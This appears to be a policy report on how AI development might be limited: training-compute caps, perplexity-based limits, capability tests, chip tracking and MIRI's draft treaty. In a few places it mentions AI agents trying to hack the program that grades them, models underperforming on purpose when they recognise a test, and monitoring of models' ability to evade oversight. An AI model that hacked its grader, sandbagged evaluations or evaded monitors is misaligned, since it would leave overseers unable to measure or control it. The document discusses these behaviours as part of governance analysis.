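Developers can also train a new model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. The new model learns from worked solutions and needs much less compute than the better one did. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute used to train such a model is a poor guide to how it acquired its abilities. A developer under a cap could distil a foreign model trained with more compute than the cap allows, or a model trained before the cap began.

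Ord describes how distillation could improve the leading models, not only those that are behind, even if every teacher were below the cap. Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program began with a network that suggested moves by something like intuition. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, so the two together played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

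A language model could go through the same cycle if long reasoning produced better answers than the model normally gives, and further training taught it to give those answers straight away. Ord thinks this might lead to explosive growth in capability. The cycle should work best where a program can check the results, as in Go or mathematics. In subjects such as politics or military planning, where nobody can score an answer reliably, the model might learn to repeat its own mistakes. The operations used to generate training data could count toward the cap on a training run, but an auditor would then have to trace where the data came from, possibly through several earlier models and companies.

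### Thousands of copies

The owner of a finished model can run as many copies as their chips allow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found a solution in 88 hours. A single agent would need about a century of nonstop work to match those 880,000 hours. If each agent had kept one H100 busy at the rate in the worked example, the work would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over 1% of the compute used in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

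Copies help less when a task cannot be divided or when nobody can tell which of 10,000 answers is right. The Navier–Stokes agents benefited because a computer could check their proof. But AI research, which supporters of limits worry about most, also includes experiments that many agents can run at once and whose results they can measure.

The number of agents that the world's chips can support is growing faster than the chips' total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the number of agents grows by a factor of 4.6 over a year, and computing capacity by a factor of 2.6. At those rates, each unit of capacity supports almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, and a cap on training would not slow this growth.

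However, running more copies and reasoning for longer both use the same chips. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, its owner can run only 1% as many tasks at once. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on one company's total chips would therefore force the company to choose between a few copies that think for a long time and many that answer quickly.

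## Whether to set limits on loss or tested capabilities instead

A compute cap limits the computing power that goes into a model, so it restricts capabilities less as methods improve. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits that would depend largely on loss, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that loss misses much of what makes models capable. He wants companies to track several measures, including tests of what finished models can do.

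### What loss measures

To measure loss, a developer sets aside some text and keeps it out of the training data, since a model could otherwise recite it from memory. After pretraining, the model goes through this text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and the text has n tokens, then

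loss = (sum of −ln p over all n tokens) / n

A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a 90% chance, about 0.7 if the chance was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) traces perplexity to a 1977 paper in which Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM measured how hard speech-recognition tasks were. They objected to the usual measure, vocabulary size, because a thousand words are much easier to recognise if some of them nearly always follow certain others.

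A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits. A model with a loss of 0.99 could compress a million tokens into about 179 kilobytes, and a model with a loss of 0.76 could compress them into about 137. Pachocki considers this central to modern AI. In his view, most other techniques only use the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

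One big advantage of limiting loss instead of compute is that the government would not have to keep lowering the limit as pretraining methods improved. Suppose one company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a rival reaches the same loss with 10^25 because its methods are ten times as efficient. A compute cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would stop only the less efficient company, while a loss limit would treat them alike.

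A loss limit is also fairly easy to obey. Loss falls gradually during training, so a developer can watch it and stop the run in time. Scaling laws give a rough forecast of the loss before the run begins, though the forecast may be wrong if the developer has just found a much better method.

### Pachocki's figures

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki published the losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code. The perplexities below are calculated from these losses.

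| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | New abilities appear in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model begins to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

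苏 (2026) reports in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* that OpenAI's researchers watched in their internal chat as a model solved one problem after another that they had thought about for years. Nobody had trained the model for those particular problems. Pachocki does not know what the abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well by then.

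He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow. OpenAI adopted the same general plan in its essay of 30 November.

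The first limit might soon matter. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February. Starting at 0.76, a developer would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six at the newer rate, compared with 2.7 and 3.6 years at the older one.

The newer rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the drop came from catching up. Pachocki likewise attributes the drop mostly to long-running research and more compute, and only a small part to AI automation.

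Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Kaplan's curve also appears to fall faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. A small sample alone would not easily produce a sudden bend, since every model had to predict the same code. Something else would have had to change in 2026. For example, newer training data might have resembled OpenAI's code more closely. Anthropic's curve also bends, and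 it is based on different data, which is some evidence that the acceleration is real.

### Choosing the number

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with his measure: companies cannot easily compare their models' losses, a loss does not correspond to any particular task, the measure leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Losses are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 7,600. If one model divides the file into 10,000 tokens and the other into 12,500, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.61. With a limit set between those values, only the second model would appear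 to have crossed it.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are not hard. But the companies would still need to use the same test text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not their values. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an outside organisation could prepare a shared test set fairly easily. The organisation would have to decide what to include, because a model's skill at predicting code is a poor measure of its knowledge of viruses.

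It is harder to know which abilities a given loss limit would allow. After seeing OpenAI's graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A government could set the limit at 0.70, but that would restrict only how well a model predicts, and the government would have to hope that dangerous abilities appear only at a lower loss.

The problem is worse because the minimum loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, is unknown. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the loss above the minimum. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55%. Pachocki warns that very small improvements near the minimum could bring large gains in intelligence (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*). Limits spaced evenly at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

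Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about choosing the wrong loss limit because they think AI development is already going too fast. If so, a government could set the first limit at the loss of today's best model without knowing exactly where the danger begins. This works for an immediate halt to better pretraining, but not for deciding when to let development continue.

### What a loss limit would miss

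Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's public index, and GPT-5.2 scores 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but they score 138 and 159.

A loss limit could even stop the less capable of two models. GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and o3 has about 0.902, so a limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Yet o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the index and GPT-4.5 scores 137, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. Longer reasoning does not lower the loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

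Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees two further drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers can change a model's loss by adjusting how they train it or format the test. A limit on pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he says may be "a more dangerous path".

He has some reason to think so, because reinforcement learning can lead a model to seek rewards in ways its developers did not intend. For example, OpenAI's runaway agents tried to hack the program that graded them. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so it is hard to say how much more they would do under a loss limit.

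Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry about this software overhang too, because a company that broke the limit could then catch up very quickly. They also think current base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such an AI could probably help build even more capable systems without crossing the loss limit.

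### How a developer could cheat

Companies usually want to report the lowest loss they can, but under a limit on loss they would want a new model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens in the test.

A less obvious version would be enough to get past a limit. Suppose one token in every 1,000 of the test text has some rare feature, and the developer makes the model give those tokens a probability of 10^−30. Each of these tokens then adds about 69 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.77, and users might never notice the difference.

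Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training programs and data. They could also train the model a little more to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. But some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains a model to predict several tokens at once, or changes how it divides text for reasons of its own.

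Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to distort than most other measures, unless a company sabotages the test. The AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Lifland work, prefers limits on research compute but would accept a loss limit as part of a larger plan if a reasonable third party ran it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities directly

A regulator who fears that AI could help someone build a biological weapon could test models for that ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI model and some without. Testers then measure how much more often the people with the model succeed. Several companies have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough protection.

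Such a test covers everything the developer did to the model, including reinforcement learning, but it is slow, and small trials give uncertain results. Suppose four of 20 people succeed at a task without a model, and seven of another 20 succeed with its help. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

A combined index measures general ability with less effort and works even if no model has taken every test, but it is not precise enough to enforce a sharp limit. If the ceiling were 160 on Epoch AI's index, we could not be sure which side of it GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Pro was on. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, with a 90% uncertainty range of 156.4 to 161.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a three-point error equals about two and a half months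 of progress.

The result also depends on which version testers use. GPT-5.5 Instant scores only 143.6, so a ceiling of 160 would be a weak limit unless the law required testers to examine the strongest version, with as much time to reason as a determined user could give it.

Indices from different organisations can disagree as well. Anthropic built its own index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. This does not undermine the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, because both scores come from Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's index ranks the two models in the same order.

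### Why tests get harder to run

Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve. The best language model scored 43.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, when researchers published it in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. If a government wrote an MMLU score into law, the test would soon be unable to distinguish an ordinary model from a dangerous one.

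Task length has no such maximum, but measuring it becomes expensive because skilled people have to do the tasks for comparison. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If three people each attempt 20 tasks of that length, METR has to pay for 1,620 hours of work. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the same exercise a year later would take almost 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

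Comparing models with people also becomes less useful as the models improve. Models usually match or beat the skilled humans whom METR has tested on its programming and optimisation tasks, so those results no longer show how far ahead the models are. The remaining work, such as choosing a good research question, can't be checked automatically, so experts have to judge it. They may disagree or fail to recognise a good answer.

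A model that recognised a test could also do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions, and a company subject to a capability limit would have little reason to check whether this had happened. Loss is less vulnerable to this because developers measure it using only the probabilities a model gives to tokens, and they do so before most of the training that teaches the model to pursue goals.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy concluded that capability tests were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected of them. That role was already large in 2024, when 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

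### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, regulators need to know how much AI research is already done by AI. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures, and estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. However, the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make it a quarter faster.

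A general index cannot replace this kind of measurement because it does not show why progress speeds up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects this is because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later, though many people attribute the company's acceleration to AI that helps with research.

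Outside evaluators with access to a company could help settle such questions. METR had extensive access when it assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the public cannot check most of its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep useful secrets from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. A regulator could demand to see the evidence, but the public would probably then have to trust the regulator.

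### Combining the measures

Loss and tested capability have not moved together in recent years. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while its models' scores climbed. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a similar change. A regulator who followed only one measure would have missed a large change. In a research note of 5 December, METR's researchers hypothesize that scores can rise even if the underlying predictions hardly improve, because models also differ in how well they use a long answer.

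Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others, and outside evaluators would check its work. This partly answers Mowshowitz, who complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan admits that the evidence is preliminary and that there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

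To turn several measures into a limit, someone has to decide which results would stop development. Suppose three independent tests each detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. If one alarm is enough to stop development, the tests catch 99% of dangerous models but also stop 27% of safe ones. If all three tests must agree, they stop almost no safe models but miss about half of the dangerous ones.

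Each measure is most useful at a different stage. A government could closely examine training runs whose planned compute exceeds a threshold, watch the loss during those runs, and test each finished model before the company uses it for research or sells it. The test results would determine whether the company could go ahead.

| | Training compute | Loss | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Yes | Roughly, from scaling laws | No |
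| Comparable across companies | Yes, after converting between chips | Only with shared text and a common unit | Only if testers use the same tests and conditions |
| Hard to game | Fairly, if auditors see every run | Only with technical audits | No, since companies or models can hold back |
| Covers post-training | Only if the rule counts it, and then only the amount | No | Yes |
| Checkable by outsiders | Yes, with access to chips and records | Yes, with access to the base model | Yes for public models, but internal ones require access |

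## What a cap on training compute would contain and how it could be checked

The European Union and two American states already have laws that impose extra duties above a certain amount of training compute, but these laws don't cap it. The most detailed proposal for a cap is MIRI's draft agreement, which would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and have American and Chinese inspectors enforce it. How well they could enforce it depends largely on where the cap is set, because a developer needs fewer chips to break a lower cap, and small groups of chips are harder to find.

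### Why regulators start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of why compute suits regulation. Large-scale AI development is easy to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few firms make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

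The other things a developer needs are harder to control than computing power. In the 1970s, for example, the US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to them.

Sastry and colleagues did not all agree on which policies to adopt. They advised regulators to leave small amounts of compute alone, partly to protect privacy. That advice becomes harder to follow as better methods make small amounts of compute more powerful.

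### Thresholds in existing law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows changes to this threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

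California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Biden's order also required reporting on data-centre clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, but Trump's revocation ended that requirement too.

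None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. They also rely on developers to report their own compute, and neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures. Self-reporting may be good enough when exceeding a compute threshold means more paperwork. A cap needs inspectors because a company that would have to cancel a profitable model has a much stronger reason to understate its compute.

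### What MIRI's agreement would require

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets different rules for different sizes of training run:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first show inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
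- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to an existing model, including models that developers built before the agreement.

The last rule deals with models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people had downloaded many of them. Governments can't recall the copies, but they could prevent anyone from training them much further.

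The cap is below what leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and to leave a margin in case better methods get more capability from the same compute. An international technical body could make exceptions for projects such as medical software and self-driving cars.

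The agreement would also cover chips. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Countries would have 120 days to move these chips and submit a register of them, which they would update every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

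The United States and China would form the council in charge, and each could veto any decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could act alone to lower the limits for up to 30 days.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

At the rate in the worked example, 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 16 H100s deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A small laboratory could therefore cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days without declaring its chips, but it would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about seven days and two years, because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers and so perform more operations per second.

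Larger groups of chips are much faster:

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A developer would need about 80 chips to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a year, and about 80,000 to exceed a cap of 10^27. Inspectors who can reliably find only very large data centres could enforce the higher cap but not the lower one.

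### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

Some proposals set the cap at 10^27 FLOP. The table compares these proposals with existing law, using the example of a model that takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Rule | Duties begin at | Forbidden above | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | Allowed, with duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No limit | Allowed, and too small for the law to cover |
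| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Allowed, with a report |

Miotti's treaty draft and MIRI's set the same cap on training compute. Both are meant to stop general AI from advancing, so the cap is below the compute used to train the leading models when each was written. Under Miotti's draft, countries would also meet at least once a year to review the cap, which is expected to fall as methods improve.

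Aguirre intends his cap only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and in early 2025 it was higher than the compute of any existing model. He admits that a cap will not prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. Below the cap, he would rely on licences and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. The strictest rules would apply to systems that are highly capable, general and able to act by themselves.

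He would also cap a finished system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, the output of 250,000 H100s at the rate in the worked example. This would partly close a gap in a training cap, which doesn't restrict longer reasoning or the use of many copies, but the limit is generous. If each of the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem fully used one H100, together they ran at 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 4% of the limit.

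*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which include a numerical threshold. One of the four, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would cap training compute at 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. That cap is a thousand times the one Miotti preferred two years earlier.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a cap of 10^27 would not affect most frontier work for now. It would be fairly easy to enforce, but it might never prevent the system people fear from being built. MIRI's cap would immediately stop the leading companies' training runs, but would also forbid many models that have proved useful and fairly safe.

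### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find the ones already sold and check what all of them are used for. Tracking new chips is the easiest because AI chip production depends on so few companies. These include TSMC, ASML and the only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging until it was installed in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic industry makes tracking new chips harder, but Scher and colleagues still think it is quite feasible.

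Much of the information such a system would need already exists. Manufacturers keep sales records, and American export controls require some knowledge of where chips go. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the controls give officials no way to check what happens to a chip after it is sold. There is also no international register of chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes ways to close part of this gap. Auditors could direct a live video tour of a data centre, which is a fairly well-established method. A newer idea is for officials to ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. A buyer who had passed them on could not return them. Export officials could try such methods now, and a treaty could adopt the ones that work.

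Chips that left the factory before tracking began are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

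Most of the missing chips are probably scattered among ordinary owners. But if 1% of a million missing chips were in one secret facility, those 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Inspectors could account for more than 99.9% of the world's chips and still miss a serious violation of MIRI's cap.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's help. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 chips resembles many other commercial buildings, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

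Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and inspectors could plausibly visit each one. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can, but nobody outside the agencies knows how small. A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. This is harder than using one large cluster, and MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes distributed training easier.

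Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites, because a few sites hold most of the chips. Governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Reaching the smallest clusters would take about two years. But groups of about 80 chips, which could break the cap within a year, would be among the last that inspectors found.

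MIRI's draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, in which a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. In MIRI's draft, the council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft would be much stronger with the convention's rule, although both countries might then be less willing to sign.

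### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre would be allowed to run existing models but not to train a forbidden one. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Programs can use these records to recognise AI training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, one group of such programs was right 95% of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

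Even if nobody disguised forbidden jobs, a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs and ten of them are forbidden. If the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it catches nine or ten of the forbidden ones but also flags about 50 legal ones. Inspectors would have to investigate the flagged jobs before concluding that anyone had broken the rules.

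MIRI's draft would also have operators declare what each job does. Inspectors would rerun some jobs and check that the results match. Cameras and meters outside the chips would show whether anyone had used the chips for undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, where inspectors could record a fingerprint of all the data that passes, so that neither country has to rely on a processor that only the other trusts. These methods are still being researched, and no country has used such a system to verify a treaty.

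A cruder method that might work sooner is for inspectors to replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so the chips could still answer users' questions but could hardly train a large model. If the inspectors were still unsure, they could switch the chips off and check that the chips stayed off.

It is far harder to judge whether permitted inference is harmless. Scher and colleagues at MIRI mostly set this problem aside because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. By that reasoning, an agreement signed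 now would need more intrusive checks than their draft contains.

### Controls built into the chips

Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if chips automatically reported how they were being used. Aguirre points out that many phones already have secure hardware that accepts only approved software and lets the owner lock a stolen device remotely. With similar hardware, an AI chip could stop after a certain number of operations until a regulator sent a new licence, which might need signatures from more than one government. The chip could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

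A monitoring station could also check roughly where a chip is. Each chip would hold a secret key that it uses to sign messages. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the station sends a chip a message and receives a signed reply within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres.

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a less optimistic assessment. H100s contain counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors apiece. Together they would equal about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so they would take up little space, but nobody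 has built a working prototype of a secure meter.

Developing a reliable meter would take between 18 months and four years, and getting enough new chips with the meter into use would take about four more years. If serious work began now, reliable meters would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing chips within one or two years of having a secure design, provided that inspectors already knew where the chips were. Either way, any agreement would depend on in-person inspections in its first years.

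Aguirre may still be right about a first version, since simple controls could be enough for a national law that companies mostly want to obey. Two rival governments would need controls that survive attacks by each other's engineers, or that at least reveal tampering.

### Whistle-blowers

People who work on a secret project can reveal what satellites and meters miss. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, void any confidentiality agreement that kept them silent, and offer asylum to them and their families. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protections. Some countries have domestic whistleblower rules to build on, and the EU protects people who report violations of its AI Act.

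The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Whistle-blowers are therefore least useful for detecting the small facilities that satellites also miss.

Informants would also face much greater risks in some countries than in others. A government that broke the agreement by hiding a data centre would probably also break its promise not to punish informants. Asylum helps only those who can leave the country, and people with families there may stay silent.

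### Restricting research

MIRI's draft also restricts research, because better methods would weaken the cap. The restrictions cover work on better ways to train general AI, ways to train across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make those chips. The technical body would decide which projects governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

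The obvious objection to a ban on teaching and publishing is that it restricts speech and science in a way that a limit on chips does not. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent an American law of 1946 under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the control of encryption in the 1990s, which Kapoor and Narayanan use as an example of government overreach.

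AI research would also be harder than bomb design to separate from ordinary science. A more efficient way to train a general model might help a hospital or a safety researcher as much as a company that wants superintelligence. Much of the knowledge is already in textbooks. Sastry and colleagues also worry that people who obey the law would give up such knowledge while others kept using it.

Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, governments would eventually have to intrude on far more people. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s has to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would then have to look for a few home computers. At the sixfold rate that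 Ho and colleagues estimated, the limit would fall below one chip in about 19 months. A single discovery could also use up years of the safety margin at once. According to one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute models needed by a factor of about seven.

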